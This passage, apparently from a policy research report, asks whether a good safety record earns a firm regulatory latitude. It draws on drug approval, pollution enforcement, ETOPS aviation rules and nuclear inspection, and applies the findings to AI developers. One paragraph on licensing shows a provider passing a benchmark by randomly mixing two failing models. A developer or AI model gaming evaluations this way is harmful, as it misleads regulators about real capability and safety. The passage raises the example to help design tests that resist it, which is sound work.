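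The utility announces that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keep quiet about generous mistakes. A less able official then has a reason to be generous, because nobody will notice if she is wrong. But if she were always generous, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and she would be tempted to make one. So she follows her hint some of the time and is generous regardless of it the rest of the time, and companies get more leniency than they should.

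Leaver tested this on US state utility commissions, on the theory that officials with longer terms worry less about their next job. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly probability of a price review by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points for utilities with the lowest operating expenses. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. The increase in reviews suggests that the main effect of longer terms was not to give utilities more time to win officials over, since that should have made reviews rarer.

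The evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, a critique of the published version, reports that between 1982 and 1990 the share of utilities facing a review fell from 64% to about 5% in states that shortened terms, and from 57% to 25% in states that kept long ones. The estimated effect was significant only at the 10% level, and newly appointed officials may just need time to learn the job. The Cicero Institute adds that large firms can complain loudest, so it may be hard to tell fear of complaints from capture.

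A safety regulator may have the opposite bias. An accident after an approval makes headlines, but hardly anyone notices the lost benefits of a product that never reached the market. An official who fears public mistakes would then be too strict, as FDA officials are often accused of being. A clean record might help a developer here because, if something goes wrong, the official can more easily defend having trusted a company with a good history. Neither Carpenter nor Leaver models this. But a developer with many loyal users could make a refusal very unpleasant for the official, even with a poor record.

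### Test releases and rules that deter unsafe developers

Two recent models deal with AI directly, and neither includes the developer's past. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models one developer that expects its system to do less harm to society than the public expects. The regulator allows full release at once if the benefit to one more user exceeds the harm that the extra use is expected to do to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator limits the system to a test group, then either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

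The size of the test group matters because a small test may reveal nothing. In the model, the chance of learning something is (users/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which learning something is certain and α sets how quickly the chance rises. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of revealing something and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. A larger test also causes more harm if the system is dangerous.

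Taxes work less well than this two-stage rule. A developer that must pay for the damage it causes will still release too much if it wrongly expects to cause little. The regulator could tax expected damage in advance and correct for the developer's optimism. But unlike a limit on users, this would require the regulator to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

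The second stage grants latitude in return for a record, but the record covers only one system during its own test, and the next system starts without one. If the model included a developer's history, that history would probably affect the regulator's initial uncertainty. Guerreiro and colleagues define expected harm so that it rises with uncertainty, so a well-known developer could skip the test because it was familiar, because it was safe, or both. They also assume that a withdrawn system does no further harm, which is plausible for a system that runs on the developer's own servers but not for one that anybody can download and keep.

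Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design licences that unsafe providers would choose not to buy. A provider pays a fee to enter the market, and its licence lets it earn more the better its system does on tests. In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and the most a provider can earn is 250. Suppose a provider earns 250 if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If unsafe systems pass at most 6% of the time, their providers expect to earn no more than the fee, so they have no reason to enter. A provider whose system passes half the time expects to earn 125 before the fee.

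Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider and keep in every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant, and the set of non-compliant systems includes its own boundary. Many checklists break the first condition. Suppose a system must score above 70% on each of two tasks, and a provider has two models that both fail, one scoring 95% and 50% and the other 50% and 95%. If the provider sends each request to one of them at random with equal probability, it scores 72.5% on both tasks and passes without having improved either model. The regulator can prevent this by also banning such mixtures, but then it shuts out some providers that meet the standard.

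The scheme assumes that providers know how good their systems are and care only about expected earnings from the licence. A company entering the market to impress investors might pay the fee anyway, and a company unaware of a dangerous flaw won't screen itself out. But where the scheme works, a newcomer needs no track record to enter, and a developer with ten good years gets no easier terms.

### Developers that change between products

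Carpenter's model assumes that a firm's part of the danger never changes, so what the regulator learns about it from one product still holds for the next. This is his least realistic assumption for AI, because developers can change a lot from one model to the next. If a developer's part of the danger shifts by a random amount with variance 0.5 between products, and the regulator learns as much from each product as before, its uncertainty about an established developer settles at 1 before every review. That is the same as for a newcomer, so being known no longer gives an advantage. With a variance of 0.1, the uncertainty would settle at about 0.37, and some advantage would remain. In Holmström's model, this kind of drift helps keep a developer's incentive from fading, but here it reduces what a developer gains from having a record.

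Each generation of AI models can also do things that the last one couldn't, whereas Carpenter draws every product's own danger from the same distribution. If the variance of the product's part were 9 instead of 1, a developer with four approved products would start with a total uncertainty of 9.2, which is 8% below a newcomer's 10. In the earlier example, the reduction was 40%. A regulator therefore learns least from past conduct when a developer asks to deploy something really new, which is also when latitude is most valuable to the developer.

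He also assumes that a product's danger is unrelated to how well it works. In AI, danger and usefulness often increase together, since a model that is better at finding security flaws is more useful to both defenders and attackers. The public may therefore press hardest for approval of the systems that should get the longest review.

A regulator of frontier models would have few cases to learn from. The FDA received more than 10,000 new drug applications between 1950 and 2004, whereas a frontier developer might submit a few major models a year. Carpenter points out that departing officials take their knowledge of firms with them, and he suspects that firms with a strong public reputation are hurt less by this. Officials at a new AI agency with high turnover might know about a developer largely from the news.

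## Statistical studies of drug approval and pollution enforcement

Drug approval is a good place to look for rewards for a good record, because the same companies return to the FDA for decades and lose sales with every month of delay. The FDA has also handled enough drugs for researchers to work out which kinds of company get faster approvals. Most of the published studies, though, measure a company's size, experience or prestige instead of its safety. Studies of pollution enforcement do measure companies' records, but they mainly show what happens to companies with bad ones.

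### Size and experience in drug approval

Olson's *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997) compared FDA review times from 1990 to 1992. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, she found shorter reviews for companies that spent heavily on research and for those that sold little besides drugs. Her *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (2002) adds that large, experienced and foreign-owned companies also got faster reviews. Olson's explanation is that reviewers take most of these traits as signs of a good product. She may be right, but a large, specialised company that spends heavily on research can still have a poor history of side effects.

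Olson studied only drugs that won approval. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested Carpenter's theory of familiarity on 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA never approved. Adding the unapproved drugs roughly doubled the estimated effect of company size. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the companies with the highest sales, but only 15% of those from small companies.

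They then controlled for how many drugs each company had already submitted, and the effect of size fell by about 31%. A company with six more past submissions could expect a review about three months shorter. A company with 30 submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one. The average approved drug took about 25 months.

Carpenter and his co-authors attribute between 30% and 55% of large companies' advantage to familiarity. Merged companies won approval about seven months sooner, and the higher figure depends on treating this largely as an effect of familiarity. The paper's reasoning is that a merger often joins two companies that the FDA already knows. But the count of submissions restarts at each merger, so the merger variable combines the parent companies' experience with anything else that merged companies have in common, which probably makes the lower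 figure safer.

Carpenter's theory also predicts that regulators favour the first drugs to treat a disease, and including this effect brings the explained share to as much as 70%. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis separated drugs into broad disease categories. Publicity seems to have mattered more. When a disease had 289 more mentions in the *Washington Post* (one standard deviation), its drugs were approved 8.7 months sooner. That is almost three times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in submissions, though the estimate comes from a smaller sample.

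None of this measures safety. The count of submissions includes drugs that the FDA refused, and it stays the same if an approved drug later hurts people. Carpenter and colleagues therefore can't test the theory's claim that familiarity can outweigh a slightly below-average safety record. Experienced companies may also write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues doubt this explanation, because submissions mattered even more for merged companies. These companies usually keep their experienced regulatory staff, but the FDA has to get to know the new company.

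The drug approval data show little sign that companies used political influence to get faster approvals. Foreign companies can't legally contribute to US campaigns, yet their drugs were approved about two months faster than those of American companies. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the analysis included past submissions. However, the analysis used lobbying figures from only 1997 and 1998 to represent two decades.

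An earlier study seems to contradict the starting point that larger companies get faster approvals. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found no evidence of this, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The measure of size may explain the conflict, because in the 2004 paper size has a clear effect when the analysis uses the logarithm of sales and almost none when it uses sales in dollars. The 2003 study also found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. That is about as much time as a single company saved by having six past submissions, but the added staff shortened reviews for every applicant.

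The FDA might be right to trust large companies if their drugs turn out to be safer. In *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting tested their theory on FDA approvals, using two measures of mistaken approval. Under particular conditions, larger companies had fewer mistaken approvals. That would justify some trust in large companies as a group, rather than trust based on any one company's record.

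### The effect of deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing drugs, and the FDA promised to review the most novel drugs within six months and the others within twelve. Average review times fell from about 30 months to under 20 months within two years, and to under 12 months within six years.

The advantages that Olson had found mostly disappeared after the reform. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, compared drugs approved before the reform with those approved from 1993 to 1995 and found that reviewers had become less responsive to differences between companies. Only foreign ownership still sped up a review, and by less than before. A likely reason is that a regulator that must answer every company within a year can't shorten reviews much further for the companies it trusts. Similar deadlines for AI models would help newcomers,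 but might also mean that an excellent record does little to speed up a developer's reviews.

Carpenter and his co-authors found less change. In their data, the advantage of size was almost the same before and after 1992, while the effect of past submissions halved but remained significant. Olson's post-reform figures cover only three years and exclude unapproved drugs, so they may understate the remaining advantage.

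Newer evidence suggests that experience is still linked to faster drug approval, but company size may not be. In the conference poster *What Determines the Duration of BLA Approvals*, Li studied approvals of biologics (drugs made from living organisms) from 2013 to 2020. Companies with past approval experience got faster reviews, but neither company size nor lobbying had a significant effect. Size may still have made a difference that the study didn't detect, especially since it covered a narrow class of drugs. Past approvals are a slightly better sign of quality than past submissions, since the FDA had at least accepted the earlier products, but they don't show how those products performed afterwards.

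### Prestige and drug withdrawals

*Arbiter of science* (2012) covers 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with high status in science won approval faster. Their advantage was larger for drugs that treated neglected diseases and after a major withdrawal in the industry, when another product's safety might have been on reviewers' minds.

Status in unrelated fields had a stronger effect than status in the drug's own field, which should have mattered most if reviewers used status as a clue to a company's competence. The paper concludes that reviewers were responding partly to values, not only to technical concerns. Status might still indicate general competence, but it is a poor substitute for a record of harm. Like Olson's work, the study leaves out drugs that were not approved.

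The result after withdrawals suggests that a serious incident at one AI developer might make officials rely more on the prestige of the others. A famous laboratory could then gain an advantage over an obscure competitor with an equally good safety record. It might still be no better off than before the incident, since reviews could become slower for everyone.

None of these studies reports a comparison of companies with equal experience, size and status but different numbers of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Such a comparison would directly test the value of a safety record. Pollution regulators, however, keep lists of each plant's violations, which researchers have used.

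### Inspecting by past violations

*Regulatory dealing* describes a long-standing puzzle in American pollution enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violators it found, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, but companies complied much of the time anyway. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage when Penalties Are Restricted*, explained this by supposing that the regulator treats plants differently according to their past behaviour.

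Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs a plant $100,000 a year and the largest legal fine is $150,000. If every plant has a 30% chance of inspection each year, a violation costs $45,000 on average, so no plant complies. Now suppose that the regulator divides plants into two groups:

- In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 10% and there is no fine, but a plant caught in violation moves to the strict group.
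- In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50% and violators pay the full fine. A plant that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of returning to the lenient group.

With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the lenient group instead of the strict one is worth about $357,000 to a plant. A plant that violates in the strict group expects to pay $75,000 in fines and gives up a 10% chance of moving back to the lenient group next year, which is worth about $32,000 today. The total of $107,000 is more than the cost of compliance, so the plant complies. Plants spend half their time in each group. The average chance of inspection is still 30%, but plants now comply half the time and never pay a fine.

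The plant complies only while it is in the strict group. When it returns to the lenient group, a violation saves it $100,000 and risks only about $32,000, so it pollutes again. Good standing is valuable in this example because it lets the plant break the rules cheaply. An AI developer that earned lighter inspection might also be tempted to break the rules, and a regulator that offered it would still need some threat to deter violations.

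Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold if plants differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play a version of the game in a laboratory. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attributed to limits on how well people calculate.

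*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) describes a scheme in which a plant's record affects only whether it leaves the strict group. The regulator picks plants for that group at random, and a plant leaves only after an inspection finds it in compliance. The scheme needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, but it can treat a plant strictly even if it has done nothing wrong, which might be hard to defend in public.

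### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of basing enforcement of US air pollution law on plants' past violations. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections and higher fines until they resolve every outstanding violation.

A Texas oil refinery got the label in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have been open and a pipeline leaked. The next year the refinery had a small release like several earlier ones, but the fine was double because of the label. It lost the label in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

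The data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. The table gives quarterly averages from the 2019 revision of the working-paper version by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018). The average fines include quarters when a plant paid nothing.

| Status | Chance of inspection | Chance of a fine | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 | 0.3% |
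| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.8% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

High priority violators might pay higher fines because they commit worse violations. To separate the effect of a plant's history from the effect of its current conduct, Blundell and his co-authors needed a model of how plants respond to the threat of higher fines.

A two-period case in the paper's online appendix shows the logic. A plant has one violation in the first period. It can invest θ in a repair that succeeds with probability q. A new violation appears in the second period with probability p, whatever the plant does. Inspectors see every violation, but the regulator dislikes imposing fines. It therefore wants a rule that makes the plant invest while keeping fines as low as possible.

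The table applies three possible rules to a repair that costs $300,000 and works 75% of the time, with a 50% chance of a new violation. The dollar figures are invented. A plant that is indifferent between investing and not investing is assumed to invest.

| Rule | Smallest fine that makes the plant invest | Average fines it still pays over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine for each outstanding violation, in each period | θ/q = $400,000 | $700,000 |
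| A fine only when two violations are outstanding | θ/(pq) = $800,000 | $100,000 |
| A fine only for failing to invest after a violation | θ = $300,000 | $0 |

Under the fixed fine, the plant pays $400,000 in the first period, before it can fix anything. In the second period it has on average 0.25 old violations and 0.5 new ones, which cost another $300,000. If the regulator fines only double violations, the plant pays $800,000 when the repair fails and a new violation appears. The chance of that is 12.5%, so the average fine is $100,000.

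Under the last rule, the penalty depends on the plant's history. A plant that invested in a repair pays nothing even if the repair failed, and the threat of a penalty for not investing is enough to make every plant under the rule invest. This costs everyone little, but the regulator has to know whether the plant invested. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a penalty for leaving a known flaw alone, with no penalty for an honest attempt to fix it that failed.

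Blundell and colleagues inferred the costs of investment and enforcement from when real plants chose to invest. They then simulated a system in which regular and high-priority violators paid the same fines and the high-priority label cost a plant nothing. If total fines stayed constant, pollution damages would rise by 164%. Keeping damages constant would require raising total fines by 519%.

These figures depend heavily on whether the model lets costs differ between plants. In the working paper, where the estimates are slightly different, damages rise by 167% if costs differ but by only about 21% if all plants have the same costs. The model with different costs fits plants' repeated investments much better, so the larger figure deserves more weight. But it is also uncertain, because it reflects a rise in average damages per plant per quarter from $1.5 million to $4.0 million, and the second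 number has a standard error of about $1 million.

In the simulation, inspectors still visit violators more often, so the estimates measure the value of escalating fines and of the label, but not of escalating inspections. The whole system may therefore be worth more. Steeper escalation would add little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduces damages by less than 3%.

The EPA data don't record what plants spend, so Blundell and colleagues infer investments, mostly from notes that a plant has resolved a violation. They checked these inferences against Texas records of pollution-control equipment. Among plants in both datasets, 45% of the inferred investments had a matching installation within a year. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the two sources record events at different times, but the measure clearly contains errors.

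### Punishing bad records and rewarding good ones

In the Clean Air Act model, only a plant that is out of compliance decides whether to invest. A compliant plant is treated the same after ten clean years as after one. At best, it faces an ordinary rate of inspection and hardly any fines. A good record doesn't allow it to emit more or run a riskier process.

The estimate is therefore good evidence that a regulator can reduce harm by treating repeat offenders more harshly, but it doesn't show that good conduct earns permission to do riskier things. The difference matters less for a developer's incentive to be careful, because the threat of losing $10 million can motivate it as much as the prospect of gaining the same amount. But it matters a great deal to a developer that spends money on safety now because it expects to be allowed to deploy something later that others can't. If regulators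 only punish, that developer will avoid penalties but won't get the permission.

Regulators also have a reason to punish bad records more readily than they reward good ones. They can resume frequent inspections if a clean plant starts violating the rules again, but permission for something riskier is hard to withdraw without loss, as in Carpenter's model of approval.

Some evidence suggests that good conduct brings lighter treatment. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to cut pollution. They found support for the theory that regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny and that companies joined partly for this reason. However, the reward was for joining a voluntary programme rather than for having a clean history.

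*Regulatory dealing* models enforcement as something closer to a trade, in which the regulator tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others. That would give a company latitude in return for good conduct, but it would let the company do harm in one place because it had been careful in another. The model is a rival to Harrington's explanation of the EPA's behaviour, and an outsider who saw only an unpunished violation couldn't tell which was right.

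*Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting* (Decker 2003) is the closest match to the claim about AI developers, because it uses actual compliance records and the permits allow companies to do something new. Decker measured how long environmental agencies took to issue air and water permits for industrial projects, and found that plants or companies with fewer violations got permits for major projects more quickly.

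Even so, Decker's result concerns how quickly companies got permits, and it doesn't establish that agencies would approve projects for clean companies that they would refuse to others. Careful companies may submit better applications or propose cleaner projects, which could explain shorter waits. Permit delays also varied with local unemployment, so agencies apparently considered jobs as well as compliance. A difference in waiting times can't show whether agencies sped up permits for companies with good records or delayed them for companies with bad ones.

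Decker also found that when agencies considered changes to an existing plant, they focused on whether it had obeyed the law. A new plant had no compliance history, so the company's voluntary control of pollution mattered. If AI regulators behaved similarly, a developer asking to extend an existing service would benefit most from a clean compliance record, while one opening a new kind of service might gain more from precautions the law did not require.

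## Rules that grant permission in return for a record

A few regulators have written rules that grant a specified permission to a company with a specified record. These rules are more direct evidence than waiting times of what a good record is worth to a company. Perhaps the clearest example is the US rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest airport. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used these rules, known as ETOPS (extended operations), in some form since 1985.

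### Engine shutdowns and months of service

For decades, US rules kept twin-engine aircraft close to airports so that pilots could reach one if an engine failed. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit back to 1936, when an airline flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show there was a landing field at least every 100 miles. From 1953, twin-engine aircraft had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 in 1985 and 180 in 1988.

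Each longer limit requires a better record. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the earlier guidance into binding rules, describes two records. One is how often engines shut down in flight on that model of aircraft, across all airlines worldwide, and the other is the experience of the airline seeking permission.

| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Engine shutdowns in the world fleet | Experience of the airline |
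|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | At most 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 20,000 hours) | 12 consecutive months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | At most 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 50,000 hours) | 12 consecutive months of flying them under the 120-minute limit |

Beyond 180 minutes, the limit is generally 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The rate is an average over the latest 12 months. The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires the world fleet to have run at least 250,000 engine-hours first. A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes, but the manufacturer must list repairs and changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in September 2026 contains the same limits.

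A good record earns permission to fly twin-engine jets farther from an airport, which is valuable because it lets airlines take more direct routes. Boeing (2011) announced that the FAA had authorised versions of its 777 to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport, and said that its twin-engine jets had made more than 7 million extended-range (ETOPS) flights since 1985.

### Why the record predicts the risk

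A twin-engine aircraft can fly safely on one engine, so the main danger is that the second engine fails before it lands. A simplified calculation shows how the shutdown rate bears on this. Let λ be the number of shutdowns per engine-hour, T the length of the flight in hours and D the time needed to reach an airport. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is about 2λT, and the chance that the other one stops on the way to the airport is about λD. If the two failures are independent,

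risk of losing both engines on a flight ≈ 2λ²TD

On an eight-hour flight at the 120-minute limits, the shutdown rate λ is 0.00005 per hour and the diversion time D is 2 hours, so the risk is about 1 in 12.5 million. At the 180-minute limits, it is about 1 in 52 million. The aircraft is safer at the 180-minute limits even though it may fly farther from an airport, because the risk rises with the square of the shutdown rate but only in proportion to the diversion time.

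Halving the rate again, to 0.01, would keep the risk the same even for a 12-hour diversion. This helps explain why the FAA chose a single rate for everything beyond 180 minutes. According to its model, independent engine failures at 0.01 were so unlikely that other dangers deserved more attention. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones.

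The record is useful because the permission hardly changes what the record measures. An engine is no more likely to stop when the nearest airport is three hours away instead of one, so the FAA can learn about long ocean crossings from ordinary flights over land. A developer that asks to give an AI agent access to bank accounts can't rely on the agent's record of answering questions in the same way, because that record contains few of the mistakes the agent could make with money.

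Even for engines, the shutdown record is an imperfect measure of the risk on ETOPS flights. The shutdowns that matter most for ETOPS happen during the cruise, when they are rarest. According to data in the Federal Register (2003), the shutdown rate is 6 to 16 times the average for all phases of flight during take-off, and 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during the climb. The FAA has traditionally counted shutdowns in every phase anyway, reasoning that fixing every cause makes the whole engine more reliable.

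The assumption that the engines fail independently is the weaker one. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the risk of losing both engines to a shared cause on the eight-hour flight at the limits for 180 minutes would be about 1 in 3 million, or 17 times the risk from independent failures. The FAA cites two twin-engine aircraft that landed without power, one in 1983 because it had taken on too little fuel and one in 2001 after a fuel leak that the crew hadn't noticed.

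A low engine shutdown rate isn't enough for an ETOPS permit. The rules also cover maintenance done on both engines, require newly certified designs to warn the crew when fuel is running low, and require systems for suppressing cargo fires to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. The airline must also have plans for the weather and for rescue services at the airports it might divert to. An AI regulator that copied only the limit on incident rates would leave out much of what makes ETOPS work.

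### How much flying makes a record

A fleet with 250,000 engine-hours would have five shutdowns on average at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and 12.5 at a rate of 0.05. If shutdowns occur at random, a fleet whose true rate is 0.05 has only about a 1.5% chance of having five or fewer in that many hours. The required exposure is therefore enough to distinguish an engine fit for 180 minutes from one fit only for 120.

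A single airline may not fly enough for its engine shutdown rate to be a reliable measure of safety. The FAA compares fleets of 100 and ten twin-engine aircraft, with each aircraft flying ten hours a day. The larger fleet could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. One shutdown would raise the smaller fleet's rate to 0.014, and the rate would stay there for a year even without another shutdown.

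Airlines and manufacturers feared losing their permission over a high shutdown rate, so the FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval for that reason alone. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report what it is doing about the cause. If more shutdowns follow and the FAA finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's programme, it can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw the approval. A regulator of small AI developers would face the same difficulty, and could reasonably respond to a single incident by investigating before it decides on a penalty.

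Companies also argued over which events should count toward the rate, and many comments on the proposed rule sought to reduce their number or to weaken the consequences of a high rate. Continental and United objected to counting events in which the crew never really shut the engine down. The FAA agreed to leave out events in which the engine's control system restarts it automatically, but it counts any in which a pilot cycles the start control, however briefly. It doesn't count an engine that keeps running without giving the thrust the pilot wants. Holmström's model predicts this kind of lobbying, since a narrower definition of an incident also improves the record.

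ETOPS offers some evidence that the prospect of permission made engines safer. According to the FAA, the best shutdown rate anyone thought the industry could achieve before 1985 was 0.02. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, and the FAA gave much of the credit to design changes and maintenance that companies introduced to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) explains that preventing shutdowns had not been a major aim of earlier designs, because an aircraft had to be able to fly safely after losing an engine. Under ETOPS, each shutdown also put a commercially valuable permission at risk.

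Engines would probably have improved somewhat without ETOPS, and the FAA doesn't estimate how much. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved. The FAA attributes part of that improvement to ETOPS, but it could also reflect general progress.

For aircraft with more than two engines, the FAA's risk calculations gave very high limits for acceptable engine shutdown rates. The FAA left these limits out of the certification standard because it worried that publishing them might encourage manufacturers to accept less reliable engines than they were already making.

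### Tests in place of service: the Boeing 777

A new aircraft has no service record. Under the usual rules, it would have to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours and then spend a year flying under the 120-minute limit before it could qualify for 180. Boeing wanted its 777 to have the 180-minute permission from its first day in service, so the FAA drew up five requirements to stand in for the missing record:

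- Boeing had to design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent shutdowns, not just to survive them.
- It had to identify what had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and show that the 777 avoided those faults.
- It had to run each type of engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and fly a complete aircraft 1,000 times.
- Failures during testing had to be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect of aircraft that already had the 180-minute permission.
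- Boeing had to report and fix problems during development, and keep reporting them after the aircraft entered service.

Two of the seven commenters on the proposal objected to giving the 777 the full permission without experience in service. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and requiring another 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology, or 50,000 for new technology. The FAA replied that 99% of the problems that caused engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft had appeared within 3,000 flights, so the tests should reveal nearly all such problems.

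The FAA approved the first version on 30 May 1995, about a week before United Airlines began flying it between London and Washington. FlightGlobal reported that the European authorities were set to allow only 120 minutes. The regulators thus disagreed about how far tests could replace experience.

None of the 777's three engine types had a shutdown in its first year or more of service. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016, close to the limit of 0.02, and according to the Federal Register, the FAA worried that the early approval process had failed. Circumstances kept some faults from causing a shutdown, and mechanics happened to find others while doing other work. If all of these faults had caused shutdowns, the rates would have been considerably higher.

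Many of the warning signs appeared before approval. When engineers took the test engines apart, they found parts in conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions in service, but they classed these conditions as minor deviations and did not investigate how they might develop. Other problems had little to do with the design. In one case, a worker left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade, and the pilots had to shut the engine down in flight.

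The FAA concluded that it had expected too much of the flight test. If the 1,000 flights averaged two hours, which is probably generous because only 91 lasted that long, the two engines ran for a total of 4,000 hours. An aircraft with a true rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, far too high for 180-minute approval, would have completed the test without a shutdown about 82% of the time. A clean test was therefore weak evidence that the rate was low enough, although a shutdown would have been a bad sign.

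In 2003 the FAA changed the purpose of the flight test from demonstrating reliability to showing that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions. It also required engineers to take the ground-test engine apart completely and analyse anything abnormal. AI developers' tests before release are similarly weak evidence of reliability when the harm is rare.

### Credit for an earlier aircraft

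The 777's approval rested on evidence about that aircraft. Boeing came closer to asking for latitude because of its record as a developer when it next sought early approval for a new generation of its smaller 737 without the full set of tests the 777 had undergone. The FAA refused to approve the aircraft at entry into service, but cut the required experience from 250,000 engine-hours to 15,000.

One of the FAA's stated reasons was Boeing's "proven ability" to manage problems in the 777 fleet. This is an unusually direct example of a company's conduct with one product shortening the wait for another. It also mattered that the older 737s had been very reliable and that the new version had gone through most of the same tests as the 777. The decision doesn't show how many hours the FAA would have required of a manufacturer with the same aircraft but a worse history.

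The new 737 reached 15,000 engine-hours in April 1998 without an in-flight engine shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its review, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, well above the limit of 0.05 for flying up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport. The FAA withheld approval until the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020, about a year after the aircraft entered service.

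The early record without shutdowns was weak evidence that the engine was reliable. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours has a 47% chance of running for 15,000 hours without one, compared with 74% for an engine with a rate of 0.02. The credit for the 777 allowed Boeing to apply with a record too short to distinguish between the two rates.

Boeing's reputation was partly accurate. The FAA had praised its ability to correct problems, and Boeing and the engine manufacturer did correct them. But the fleet was growing so fast that new engine shutdowns occurred before they had dealt with the earlier ones. The FAA maintained that, even if it had approved the aircraft sooner, Boeing's reports would have given it time to require repairs or suspend the permission. A fast-growing AI product would test a developer's ability to fix problems in the same way.

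The rules still let a manufacturer combine tests with as few as 15,000 engine-hours. In the ordinary procedure, the FAA may also accept experience with another aircraft in place of some of the 250,000 hours. This can shorten the wait for a new aircraft, but that aircraft must supply a significant part of the total itself.

An airline can get permission without first flying that aircraft and engine for a year if it shows the FAA that its maintenance, training and planning are good enough. The FAA reported in 2008 that most approvals since the introduction of this accelerated procedure had used it.

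### Inspection, pre-certification and delegation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses each reactor's record to decide how closely to inspect it. Since 2000, it has graded plants' performance indicators and inspection findings by colour, from green through white and yellow to red. For instance, more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation turn one indicator white. A plant with only green results gets a basic programme of inspections, while worse results bring extra inspections and can eventually lead to an order to shut down.

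The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection system rewards each plant for its own record, but only to a limited extent. Even the best plants get the basic inspections, and a green rating doesn't entitle them to run a riskier reactor. The limit is sensible, because indicators can miss a serious problem. The commission regarded the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a good performer until 2002, when workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was left to hold in the pressure.

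The FDA tried something closer to the claim about AI developers. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a pilot to pre-certify makers of medical software. It planned to assess each company's culture, quality control and monitoring of its products. A company that did well could then have put lower-risk software on the market without the usual review, or with a shorter one. The FDA would have used data from real use to check whether its trust was justified.

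The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and did not adopt the scheme. It concluded that the approach didn't fit its legal powers and that Congress would have to change the law. The pilot also had few suitable products, which made the idea hard to test, so we don't know whether pre-certified companies would have made safer software. The pilot does show that a regulator that wants to reward a developer may be unable to, because the law requires it to judge each product.

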